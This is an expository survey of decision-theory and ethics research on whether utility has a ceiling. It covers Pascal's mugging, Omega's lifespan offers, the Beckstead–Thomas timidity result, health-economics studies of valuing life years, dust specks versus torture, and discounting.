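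About half the participants failed an attention check, which left 201 usable answers. Risk aversion was the least popular view. Yeo's test statistics imply that 22 of the 98 people who judged the rescue were risk-averse, and that 36 and 40 gave the other two answers. Of the 103 who judged the gas leak, either 24 or 28 were risk-averse. Neither split differs significantly from equal thirds. There was no sign that the answers depended on whether the gamble had a 90% or a 10% chance of success. In a follow-up about years of one person's life, opinion was split almost evenly on a choice between antidotes, while risk neutrality was the most common view on a choice between harms.

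If people's utility levelled off within the first 50 lives, most should have favoured the sure rescue. But a much higher ceiling would be undetectable in these answers. For example, if the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 1 billion), saving five people for certain has a higher expected utility than a 10% chance of saving 50, but only by one part in 22 million. Also, Yeo asked what the captain ought to do, not which option people preferred, and someone can prefer one option while thinking both are permissible.

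Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, ran four studies in which saving some people meant killing others. In the first, 110 participants read about a plan to stop a terrorist attack. Only 27% supported killing 99 people to save 100, while 48% supported killing one to save two, and 80% supported killing one to save 100. When the plan would save two people and had a 2% chance of killing one, which is also an expected ratio of 100 lives saved to one lost, 82% supported it. Support barely changed in the second study, which kept the ratio at two to one but raised the numbers from killing one person to save two up to killing 100 to save 200.

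The other two studies concerned a missile heading for a house. An operator can destroy it with a rocket, but the explosion may kill people in a field below. In the third study, with 616 participants, the chance of killing these people ranged from 1% to 100%, and their number changed so that the expected deaths stayed the same. Judgments did not differ significantly, so people judged a 1% chance of killing 400 much as they judged killing four for certain. In the fourth study, with 603 participants, the deaths in the field were certain and the chance that the missile would hit the house varied, while the expected number of lives saved stayed the same. Support for firing the rocket was 84% when a hit was certain, 60% when it had a 10% chance and 40% when it had a 1% chance.

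A utility function that flattens as the number of deaths grows would explain the fourth result, because removing a 1% risk to 500 people would be worth less than saving five for certain. But it would also make a 1% chance of killing 400 people less bad than killing four for certain, so support in the third study should have risen as the chance fell. Any single utility function over the number of deaths, bounded or unbounded, would have a hard time producing both results. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people regard the duty not to kill as stricter than the duty to save, which leaves them free to prefer a certain rescue to an uncertain one. People may also have noticed that with a 1% risk, the operator would almost certainly be killing someone to stop a missile that was going to miss.

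None of these gambles involved a chance below 1% or more than 500 lives, and 500 lives is far too few to reveal a ceiling that only matters at a billion. Yeo acknowledges that risk neutrality is most controversial when the chance is more like 0.001% and the outcome is very large, but did not test such gambles.

### A stranger asks for five dollars

Philosophers have had to study such odds with thought experiments. The best known is Pascal's mugging, from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" (as quoted in LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*) to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

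Writing that number takes only six characters, so the stranger can make the threat vastly worse without making it much more complicated. If people judge how likely a claim is by how complicated it is, the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Someone who values every life equally and maximizes expected utility should then hand over the money.

In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. He asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise, the offer is worth 100 happy days on average.

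Tim Freeman's version of 2011 added the St Petersburg game. Freeman asked readers to pretend that Freeman was a god who, for every dollar they sent, would flip a coin until it landed heads. If N tails came first, Freeman would improve the universe by 2^N units of utility. Each possible N adds half a unit to the expected gain if the offer is real, so any chance that it is real makes the expected gain infinite. The same reasoning applies to every further dollar.

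Freeman concluded that anyone who understood this and didn't feel moved to pay must have a bounded utility function, not be maximizing expected utility, or have found a flaw. By 7 June 2011 nobody had paid. One reader reported that a girlfriend was willing to send a dollar that would otherwise have been spent on soda, but couldn't because a PayPal account was locked.

We can't tell from the lack of payments which of the three is true, though experiments on independence already give good reason to think that people don't maximize expected utility. Also, if sending a dollar has infinite expected utility, so does keeping it for now, or doing anything else that leaves some chance of sending it later. The infinite total therefore gives nobody a reason to pay today. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's versions avoid this problem because they use only finite numbers.

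### Other reasons to refuse

The simplest explanation is that people find bigger promises less believable. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would come back with 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would come back with 20,000. Baumann (2009) points out that the mugger reveals the size of the reward only after Pascal has settled on a probability, so he can pick a reward big enough to make the deal look worthwhile at that probability. Someone who hears the offer first can lower the probability to match.

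One of Freeman's readers showed how this could work. Suppose the chance that Freeman can deliver 2^N units is 1/4^N. Each possible N then adds 1/2 × 1/4^N to the value of the offer, so the offer is worth two thirds of a unit in total, even though the reader's utility has no upper bound.

Hardly any evidence could overcome such disbelief. Suppose someone gives the original threat a chance of one in 3^^^^3, and the stranger then performs a miracle that is a trillion times more likely if the threat is genuine. The probability becomes a trillion times larger but is still practically zero. Even a lifetime of daily miracles wouldn't change that. Most people would presumably change their minds sooner, so the probabilities they assign probably don't shrink as fast as numbers like 3^^^^3 grow.

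People also have reasons to distrust threats. Paying one mugger encourages others, and a being who would kill people over five dollars might kill them anyway, or kill them because someone paid. If these possibilities were exactly as likely as the one the stranger describes, they would cancel out. Barrett (2024, *In Defence of Moderation*) considers the similar suggestion that different possible gods cancel out in Pascal's wager, and thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances always balanced exactly.

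Many people would refuse without estimating anything. Another reader observed that Freeman's offer is structured like an email scam, and refusing to send money to strangers who promise fortunes is a good rule. Such a rule can also make sense for someone who tries to maximize expected utility. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell's (2022) continuation of Bostrom's story, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility when he plans for future muggings.

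A refusal is almost no evidence of a ceiling on utility, because it has so many other possible explanations. Most people would also refuse a stranger's offer to turn five dollars into a thousand by tomorrow, but that wouldn't show that they had no use for a thousand dollars.

### Chances too small to count

The remaining explanation is that people treat very small chances as zero. Kaj Sotala proposes doing this in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, starting from the idea that expected utility is a good guide because gains and losses average out over many choices. Someone who accepted one deal a second for 60 years, each with a 10^-21 chance of paying off, would make about 1.9 billion deals and almost certainly die without a single success. Sotala suggests ignoring the chance of any event that we would expect to happen less than once in a lifetime, but concedes that this cutoff is too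 high, because it would mean not wearing seat belts.

Commenters on the post raised the deeper problem that the rule depends on how we group the risks. If a bad diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases, someone could ignore each risk separately, though the chance of getting at least one of the diseases is about 63%. Another commenter proposed an inverse lottery for people who follow the rule. Of 10,000 ticket holders, 9,999 receive $1 each and one must pay $20,000. Anyone who ignores one-in-10,000 chances will take a ticket, and the organizer makes $10,001.

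People sometimes treat small probabilities as if they were zero. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) cites an experiment in which many people judged an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In a third, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, but others paid far more than the cover was worth.

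### Lowering both chances

A person with a ceiling and a person who ignores small chances may both turn the mugger away, but we can tell them apart by lowering both chances in a choice by the same factor. Suppose one person has the utility function n/(n + 1 billion). Another values all lives equally but ignores chances below one in 10,000, and breaks ties by expected numbers. Both choose between saving 1,000 people and saving a million, at these odds:

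| Chance of saving 1,000 | Chance of saving 1 million | Person with a ceiling | Person who ignores small chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 1 million |

For the person with a ceiling, the chance of saving a million has about ten times the expected utility of the alternative in every row, because lowering both chances by the same factor doesn't change the ratio of their expected utilities. The other person switches in the second row, where one of the chances has dropped below the cutoff, and switches back in the third, where both are below it. The first switch violates independence, because the options in the second row are the options in the first, each mixed with a 99.9% chance of saving nobody.

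In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky ran this kind of test with imaginary money and found that 86% of people chose a 90% chance of 3,000 Israeli pounds over a 45% chance of 6,000. When the researchers cut the chances to 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% chose the 6,000. No utility function, bounded or unbounded, can explain that switch. Ignoring chances below a cutoff between 0.1% and 0.2% can't explain it either, because people would then have moved towards the smaller prize. They seem to have treated both chances as equally remote and picked the bigger prize, as in the table's last row.

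For money, the evidence counts against people having the steady preferences that any utility function requires, and it only partly supports a cutoff. For lives, the question is open, because Yeo kept one option certain and changed how many people it saved, while Ryazanov and colleagues varied the chance on one side at a time. Researchers could run the test in the table with hypothetical questions, but some participants would probably not believe that anyone could save a million people at such precise odds.

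### Should anyone take the long shot?

Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that for any certain good and any chance above zero, some prize is large enough that a chance of winning it is better than the certain good. In the main example, a donor can give $2,000 to a charity that would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to research with a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong, but argues that intuitions about small chances are too unreliable to settle the matter, and that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications. One of the arguments reaches tiny probabilities through many small steps, and two others apply directly to ceilings on utility.

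The first is that multiplying the number of lives in each option by the same amount shouldn't reverse a choice. Someone with the function n/(n + 1 billion) would give up the certain rescue of one million people for a 60% chance of rescuing two million, but would not give up the certain rescue of 10 billion for a 60% chance of rescuing 20 billion. If each life is worth as much as any other, Wilkinson sees no reason to treat the two choices differently. A defender of ceilings could reply that lives do have equal value, and that people may be more cautious when more is at stake. The two sides would then disagree about whether such caution is reasonable.

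Wilkinson's second argument concerns people whom nobody can now affect, such as the ancient Egyptians. Suppose the same function applies to the number of good lives in the whole of history. If there were no other good lives, the person would choose to add one million for certain over a 0.05% chance of adding a trillion. But if history already contains 100 billion good lives, the function is so flat that another million adds very little, and the gamble adds about 46 times as much expected utility as the sure thing. The right choice would therefore depend on how many people lived well thousands of years ago. One way to avoid this is to apply the function only to the difference one's own choice makes, as the earlier rescue examples did.

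If people who ignore small chances are uncertain in a certain way about how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, they must prefer the gamble, even though they know they would prefer the sure thing whatever archaeologists discovered. Someone who maximizes a bounded utility function avoids this conflict, because if they prefer the sure thing given every possible discovery, they also prefer it on average.

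Barrett defends the common-sense view and says that convictions against fanaticism grow stronger with reflection. Wilkinson has reflected just as hard and reached the opposite conclusion, so people's reflective preferences may differ on this point too. Barrett would not trade 1,000 certain lives for a 10^-18 chance of saving 10^27 lives, but would trade them for a 90% chance. A rule of ignoring small chances fits both judgments, and Barrett favours a version that ignores small chances of making an enormous difference. Barrett argues that the cutoff doesn't have to be exact, just as a heap doesn't need an exact minimum number of grains.

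Barrett objects that if 1,000 lives already bring a person close to the ceiling, it can give the wrong answer even when the chance of saving very many people is 90%. In another example, the world almost certainly contains 10 billion people, but there is a 10^-18 chance that it contains only one. Someone too close to the ceiling would rather add one life if there is only one person than 10^60 lives if there are 10 billion. These objections work against low ceilings, but the function n/(n + 1 billion) gives the answers Barrett wants in all these cases. At 10 billion lives, it is still 9% below its ceiling. It would fail in the last example only if the larger population were already above about 10^36.

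Ignoring small chances can lead people to pay for a choice and then pay again to reverse it. In Barrett's example, a person who ignores chances of 5% or less must choose between two boxes, Risky and Safe. There is a 10% chance that both are winners, in which case Risky is equally likely to contain $1 million or nothing, and Safe contains $1,000. Otherwise, Risky contains $20 and Safe contains $10. The person ignores the 5% chance of $1 million and pays extra for Safe. They then learn whether the boxes are winners. Either way, they now prefer Risky and pay again to swap, although they could have had Risky for nothing at the start. Barrett replies that fanatics face similar difficulties, but grants that people with bounded utility can avoid this one.

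### How low the ceiling would have to be

A ceiling on utility limits how much the mugger's offer can be worth, but it doesn't guarantee a refusal. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* pointed out that a person with bounded utility would still pay something for any chance that the promise is true. The amount depends on how high the ceiling is.

Suppose that $2,000 saves a life, as in Wilkinson's example, so that $5 saves 1/400 of a life on average. Someone with the function n/(n + 1 billion) pays the mugger whenever they think the chance that the promise is genuine exceeds about one in 400 billion, so they pay if they think it is one in a billion. To refuse at those odds, they would need a function that reaches half its ceiling at 2.5 million lives or fewer. But then they would rather save 2.5 million people for certain than take a 49% chance of saving everyone on Earth,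 which few people would endorse.

Some natural reasons for having a ceiling on utility put it too high to explain why someone would refuse to pay the mugger. One reply to the mugger is that a brain with 10^10 neurons has only so many possible states, so nearly all of the 3^^^3 or more people at stake would be exact copies of one another. Someone who gives no weight to extra copies has a bounded utility function. But if each neuron can be on or off, the number of possible states has about three billion digits, so this ceiling wouldn't stop them from paying five dollars to a mugger who promised to save even a tiny fraction of that many people. Anyone with a ceiling that high who refuses to pay must do so because they disbelieve the mugger, ignore chances below some cutoff or follow a rule about strangers.

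## Long series of small trades: longer lives and tiny harms

Pascal's mugger asks people to give up a sure thing for a very small chance of a huge reward in a single step, and most people refuse. A series of small trades can lead to an equally small chance, even though each trade looks favorable. *The Lifespan Dilemma* (Yudkowsky 2009) describes such a series, in which the trades are for more years of life.

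### Omega's offers

The series starts with a person who has a 20% chance of dying within the hour and an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years, a number with ten billion zeros. For a penny, a powerful being called Omega will raise the lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years and multiply the chance of getting it by 0.999999, which lowers it from 80% to 79.99992%. Omega then keeps making the same kind of offer for free, and each new lifespan is 10 to the power of the old one. Yudkowsky stipulates that the person will never run out of memory or other resources, so the extra time need not be empty.

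After about 2.3 billion trades, the chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 10^1000. Omega now offers to restore the original 80% chance for another penny. The person in Yudkowsky's story gladly pays, and has then spent two cents in total to get back to where they began.

This person preferred each gamble to the one before it, but prefers the first gamble to the last. If they would make the same trades again, their preferences are circular and no utility function fits them. If they would refuse the second time, they have changed their mind about at least one trade and ought to be able to say which. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who refuses the whole series must refuse some step, and no step looks much worse than its neighbours.

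The idea came from Wei Dai, who compared only the two ends of such a series. Someone who sees no limit to the value of a longer life must swap an 80% chance of a long life for a one-in-3^^^3 chance of a long enough one. Dai took this as a reason to reject unbounded utility. Yudkowsky added the small steps, which make rejecting the swap hard to defend too, and said he found the result confusing.

The lifespans grow so fast because some people would stop trading if they grew more slowly. Beckstead and Thomas describe a series with slower growth, in which the devil visits a dying person who has a ticket for one more happy year. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 years. But someone whose utility rises by the same amount each time their lifespan is multiplied by ten,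 and who counts immediate death as zero, would stop after about 1,000 trades. By then, another trade would raise the utility of the prize by only about 0.1%, which is no longer enough to make up for the lower chance of getting it.

That person's utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling. Omega's offers would still tempt them, because the logarithm of the lifespan jumps from ten billion to 10^(ten billion) at the first trade. Another person's utility might rise by one unit each time Omega puts another 10 at the bottom of the tower of exponents. They would stop after about a million trades, though their utility has no ceiling either, and they would continue only if the lifespans grew even faster. So stopping in one series doesn't prove that a person has a ceiling. A person who maximizes expected utility has a ceiling only if, at some point, they would refuse the trade no matter how much longer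 the new life was.

### How far a person with a ceiling would go

Suppose that dying within the hour has utility 0, the ceiling is 1, and the first lifespan has utility u. A trade is worth making only if it multiplies the utility of surviving by at least 1/0.999999, to make up for the lower chance. After n such trades, that utility is at least u × (1/0.999999)^n. It can't exceed 1, so

0.999999^n ≥ u.

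If the first lifespan is worth half the ceiling, n can be at most about 693,000. The chance of survival after n trades is 80% × 0.999999^n, so it never falls below 40%. The limits depend on how close to the ceiling the person starts:

| First lifespan, as a share of the ceiling | Most trades they could accept | Lowest chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 8% |
| 50% | 693,000 | 40% |
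| 90% | 105,000 | 72% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 79% |

Someone with a bounded utility function would go this far only if the function rose just fast enough to justify every trade. Most such people would stop much sooner. For example, if the utility of living t years is t/(t + k), where k is the first lifespan, a person accepts the first trade, which raises the utility of surviving from a half to almost exactly 1, and refuses the second.

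It would be odd to refuse the second trade, which would vastly extend the person's life while adding less than a one-in-a-million chance of dying early. That is roughly the risk of a fatal crash on a 250-mile drive, and people drive that far for a weekend away. Anyone with a bounded utility function must refuse some trade like this, though if the bound is higher, the refusal comes at longer lifespans.

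Ignoring small chances doesn't help much. Suppose a person sees no limit to the value of a longer life but treats any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. They keep trading until their chance of survival is about to drop below that level. This takes about nine million trades, and they almost certainly die within the hour. To stop when their chance of survival is 40%, they would have to treat a 39% chance as worthless.

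Some people would refuse even the first trade, for reasons unrelated to a ceiling on utility. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) describes experiments from 1998 and 2009 in which people said whether they would take a pill for a reward if one pill in the stack was deadly. Some refused however large the stack was. No utility function that gives death a finite value fits that answer, because as the stack grows, the expected utility of taking a pill approaches the utility of being alive with the reward.

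One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined asking Omega to allow suicide if life became unbearable, and being told no. A longer life could then mean more years of misery. Someone who turns down the offer for that reason may still think that good years add value without limit. Another reader suggested refusing at some arbitrary step, because our feelings about each offer come from brain processes that needn't form a consistent whole.

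### A general result

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good gambles are, whether or not it uses expected utility, must do at least one of three things:

- **Accept long odds without limit.** This is recklessness: a big enough prize is worth any odds.
- **Refuse a bargain somewhere.** For some payoff, no increase in its size can make up for some slight cut in its probability, however strictly we define "slight". Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.
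- **Give up transitivity.** A series of improvements can then end in something no better.

The argument starts with any payoff that is certain. If the theory is not timid, a bigger payoff can make up for a slight cut in the probability, an even bigger one can make up for the next cut, and so on. A finite number of cuts brings the probability below any level we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless. For someone who maximizes expected utility, timidity is the same as having a ceiling on utility.

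Beckstead and Thomas think all three options are hard to accept. One of their arguments against timidity concerns a raffle with a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 people. A redesigned machine would save 10,000 people, but 1% of the time it would malfunction and save only 999. The next redesign would save 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctioned. Each design seems clearly better than the one before. The thousandth redesign would save 10^1003 people, or nobody if it malfunctioned, so the raffle would offer a 9.9% chance of saving that many. Someone for whom saving 1,000 lives is worth more than 99% of the ceiling on utility would prefer the original machine, so they must reject at least one of the improvements.

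In another example, a person chooses between two coin flips. The first gives them 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives them 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 happy years already bring their utility close enough to its upper bound, they turn down the second flip because of the extra second of misery. With a high enough bound they would accept it, but they would still turn down a similar flip with larger numbers.

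A ceiling on utility can also make people gamble on unlikely outcomes, as in Barrett's example of the world that might contain only one person. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar case, in which historians in a utopia can't quite rule out that past generations faked the records of a happy history. A person near the ceiling may prefer a benefit that reaches only a few people, and only if the records are false, to a modest benefit for everyone alive.

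*Tiny probabilities of great value* gives an argument against timidity that generalizes Wilkinson's point about the ancient Egyptians. Suppose we can choose between a chance p of creating a great many happy lives and a much smaller chance q of creating a few. The first option is plainly better. Suppose also that a few happy lives will exist on a distant planet, but only in cases where the first option would succeed if we chose it. Counting those lives, the second option gives a chance p + q that a few happy lives exist, and the first gives a slightly lower chance, p, that very many do. A timid theory will sometimes fail to favour the first option, even though we can't affect the distant planet.

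This argument relies on the principle that our choice shouldn't depend on what happens in places we can't affect. The same article explains how the principle fails for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. One version of the St Petersburg game gives happy lives as prizes, and a worse version always gives one life fewer. If the distant planet plays whichever version we play, the principle implies that two of the better games are better than two of the worse ones. But the coin flips can be linked so that both pairs always create the same total number of lives.

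Recklessness creates another problem besides the St Petersburg game. Suppose a person would give up any finite number of happy years for a tiny chance of a long enough finite life. Living forever would be better still, so they would also give up those years for the same tiny chance of living forever. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. Such a person would take the finite reward only if they had proof that eternal life was impossible.

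Others reject the demand for a theory that covers such cases. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. Someone who accepts this view can take a few of the devil's trades and then stop. They still turn down a bargain, but they don't claim to have a rule for which trade to refuse.

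*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a weaker rule than maximizing expected utility. It forbids choosing an option only if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. In Omega's series, declining a trade gives a better chance of a long life, while accepting it gives a better chance of an even longer one, so the rule permits both. A person who follows it can stop trading at any point without being committed to a bounded utility function.

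### How people value extra years

Health economists measure how people value additional years of life so that they can compare treatments. *The Validity of QALYs Under Non-Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt and Pinto, 2005) cites a study of patients with testicular cancer. The median patient was indifferent between four years in good health for certain and an even chance of ten years or immediate death.

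If the patient maximized expected utility, four years were worth half as much as ten. Many functions have this property. Two of them make opposite predictions about the devil's series:

| Utility of t healthy years | Ceiling | Trades accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^0.756 | No | All 50,000 | Under one chance in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 years |
| 1 − e^(−0.082t) | Yes | 2 | A 99.8% chance of living 100 years |

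So we can't tell from the patient's answer whether their utility has a ceiling. The answer may not even show that later years are worth less to them, because if they treated an even chance as though it were 40%, they could value all ten years equally.

Bleichrodt and Pinto removed that ambiguity with a method that works even when people weight chances. They asked people to compare two treatments without knowing which of two diseases they had. One treatment gave 55 years of life with the first disease and none with the second. The other gave 45 years with the first disease, and people said how many years it would have to give with the second to be equally good. Suppose someone said 12. The researchers then raised the years the first treatment gave with the second disease from zero to 12, and asked the question again. Each answer adds just enough years to make up for the same loss, from 55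 years to 45, so every addition has the same utility. The additions grew longer, so later years were worth less, perhaps because people care less about the distant future.

In *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues compared utility curves with and without a ceiling in surveys of the Spanish public. They asked 977 people how many years of good health were worth as much as ten years in various poor health states. From the answers they predicted how 300 others would value lives that combined good and poor health. The curve t^0.65, where t is years of life, has no ceiling and predicted those answers clearly better than an exponential curve with one. But the questions covered only about a decade and didn't involve gambles, and a function could follow t^0.65 for a century and then level off.

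The shape of the curve also depends on the question. *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* estimated the exponent at 0.415 overall, but at 0.403 for lifespans given in days and 0.654 for those given in years. The gap may be partly because questions in days concern shorter periods.

People often prefer fewer years in poor health to more. Beyond a point that researchers call the maximum endurable time, they think further years make things worse. In *Preference Reversals*, Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker (1997) asked Dutch students about living with migraine on five days a week. Of 61 students, 37 preferred living 10 years in that state to living 20. The researchers also asked how many healthy years would be worth as much as each of these lives. Of the 37, 27 gave more healthy years for the 20-year life, even though they preferred the 10-year one.

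Across this and three similar experiments, including two about advanced breast cancer, 79 of 103 people contradicted themselves in this way. They seem to have taken a fixed proportion of whatever number of years they saw. In the breast cancer experiments, people who showed the reversal equated 25 years of illness with about 14 healthy years on average, and 50 years with about 27. Participants gave explanations such as "One should take proportions here, shouldn't one?" When Stalmeier and his co-authors pointed out the contradiction to the 27 students in the migraine experiment, only four removed it, and none gave up the preference for the shorter life. A later experiment used gambles instead of healthy years to value migraine, and 34 of 48 people still showed a reversal.

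*Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues, 2024) found similar patterns among 90 Spanish students who considered lives of up to 57 years in seven health states. When the students chose between pairs of lifespans, 48% had a maximum endurable time for at least one health state. When they ranked all the lifespans, 71% did. Another 22% made circular choices for at least one state, and only 7% always chose more years.

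A maximum endurable time puts a low upper limit on the value of years in that state of health. It implies nothing about healthy years, and utility might have no lower limit, because each year past the maximum makes things worse. But it suggests that someone might refuse Omega's offers because they imagine growing bored or ill over such a long life and expect the later years to be bad.

All these studies cover very short periods compared with Omega's. Stalmeier (2026) notes that researchers typically describe a health state as lasting ten years, followed by death. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) compared that period with people's own remaining life expectancy, and found that people tended to give health states lower values when the states lasted for their life expectancy. The longest lifespans in the studies above are 55 and 57 years. A ceiling that mattered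 only after 1,000 years would not show up in any of them.

Surveys about how long people want to live cover somewhat longer lifespans. A 2013 Pew Research Center survey found that the median American adult wanted to live to 90. When asked about medical treatments that would let people live to 120 or beyond, 56% said they would not want them. But in an online survey that Yuri Donner and colleagues published in 2016, about 80% of people wanted to live to at least 120 if they were guaranteed to stay physically and mentally healthy. More than half of those chose an unlimited lifespan.

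If someone wants no more than 90 years even in perfect health, their utility stops rising with length of life at that point. The contrast between the surveys suggests that many people who give such answers are thinking about old age and illness. The utility of people who want to live forever might still have an upper bound that it approaches but never reaches.

### From dust specks to torture

A series of small trades can also lead to an unwelcome conclusion without any gambles. In 2007 Yudkowsky asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a dust speck in the eye that bothers them for a moment. Yudkowsky thinks the specks are obviously worse, because there are so many of them. Many readers were just as sure that the torture is worse.

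*Qualitative differences*, a post on LessWrong, links a speck in the eye to torture through a chain of steps. A speck in the eye of each of 30 people is about as bad as one slap. Ten slaps are about as bad as a punch, ten punches as a small cut, ten small cuts as a deep cut, ten deep cuts as having one's tonsils out without anaesthetic, and ten of those operations as the torture. The torture is therefore about as bad as three million specks, and 3^^^3 is incomparably larger than that.

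Philosophers had drawn opposite conclusions from chains like this in the 1990s. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels used them to argue that "better than" is not transitive, meaning that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. In Temkin's version, two years of excruciating pain are better than a much longer period of slightly milder pain, which is better than a longer period of still milder pain. Enough such steps lead to a very long life with a little extra itching from mosquito bites. But most people think that life, however long, is better than the two years of excruciating pain.

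Alastair Norcross kept transitivity and accepted the trade-off. In a 1997 article, he argued by similar steps that some number of mild headaches is worse than one person's death. He also argued that we already accept such trades, because few people think we must introduce a much lower speed limit, even though it would save lives and only inconvenience everyone else.

A person can avoid both conclusions if there is a ceiling on how bad each kind of minor harm can be in total. But they must then reject at least one step of the chain, however many of the smaller harms we allow. For example, they might have to say that no number of slaps could be as bad as 10,000 punches. They can still accept that ten slaps are as bad as one punch, because the ceiling hardly matters when the numbers are small. As with Omega's offers, the step they reject looks plausible by itself.

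Many people choose the specks for a different reason. They think specks in different people's eyes never add up to anything as serious as torture, since nobody suffers more than a speck. *Qualitative differences* compares the series of pains to a range of paints from orange to red. Nobody can say exactly where orange ends, but someone who wants an orange room won't accept any number of red ones instead. On this view, we can add up harms that are alike, but no amount of bearable pain outweighs unbearable pain.

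This view and a ceiling on the total harm from specks both favor the specks over certain torture, but they differ when torture is only a risk. Suppose the total harm from specks can approach but never exceed a thousandth of the harm from the torture. A person with this ceiling would accept a one-in-2,000 risk of the torture to spare 3^^^3 people a speck each. Someone who thinks that specks can never outweigh torture would not accept even a one-in-a-trillion risk. For them, no gamble between torture and no harm is exactly as bad as the specks, which violates the continuity axiom. Their preferences therefore don't fit any ordinary utility function, bounded or unbounded.

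The two views also differ on how harms of the same kind add up. If the total harm from specks has a ceiling, the billionth speck may matter less than the first. Someone who refuses to count specks and torture in the same total can hold that every speck is equally bad, and that twice as much torture is always twice as bad.

In everyday life, people behave more like someone whose utility has a ceiling than someone who refuses any risk of agony. They drive to the shops for trivial reasons, although a crash could leave them or someone else in agony. But they might instead be ignoring such small risks, or treating a risk to an unknown person differently from certain torture.

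### What people say about adding up harms and lives

Health researchers have asked ordinary people questions that resemble the choice between specks and torture. In a person trade-off, people say how many cures of a minor condition would be worth as much as saving one life. Some respondents say no number would be enough. In a 1996 study, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people to choose whom to treat, and to value the same conditions as if they had them themselves. The treatment choices gave saving lives from about ten to many thousands of times more weight than those values did.

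If a million people each accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to cure a minor ailment, about one of them will die. Someone who would take that risk personally, but would not trade one life for a million cures, treats a certain death among strangers differently from a small risk to everyone. They might refuse the trade because they put a ceiling on the total value of cures, or because they believe people's claims to help should be compared individually rather than added together. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

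The same issue arises for populations. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any large population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Anyone who adds up well-being without limit has to accept this. Someone can avoid it by capping the total value of lives that are barely worth living, if the cap is lower than the value of the happy population. Yudkowsky thinks the conclusion seems repugnant only because of scope insensitivity.

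In 2022 Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people compare populations. People preferred populations with higher total happiness and with higher average happiness. Caring about the average led some of them to judge that adding suffering people to an even more miserable world would improve it. Prompting people to reflect strengthened their preference for the higher total. Total happiness is the standard that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, so reflection moved people away from one way of avoiding that conclusion. But the researchers did not ask people to gamble between populations, so the experiments can't show whether people put a ceiling on the value of additional lives.

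Experts still disagree about the Repugnant Conclusion after years of thinking about it. In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists published a joint statement that a theory of population ethics could be adequate even if it implied the Repugnant Conclusion. Some of the signatories reject the conclusion themselves.

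## Rewards and lives in the future

Many people care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it. If their concern falls fast enough as the wait grows, even an endless happy future has limited utility for them. This can be true of people who never tire of life and don't think the billionth person matters less than the first.

In the standard model of impatience, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1937, a person multiplies the weight they give to each year by the same factor d to get the weight of the next. Suppose no year can be worth more than M. The whole future is then worth at most

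M + dM + d²M + d³M + … = M / (1 − d).

If each year counts 3% less than the one before, d is 0.97 and the whole future is worth at most about 33 times M, the undiscounted value of the best possible year. The first century accounts for 95% of that maximum. Someone with these weights would rather have 20 of the best possible years for certain than a 45% chance of an endless series of them, because the 20 years are worth 46% as much as the endless series. If there is also a limit to how bad a year can be, then by the same calculation the value of the future also has a lower limit.

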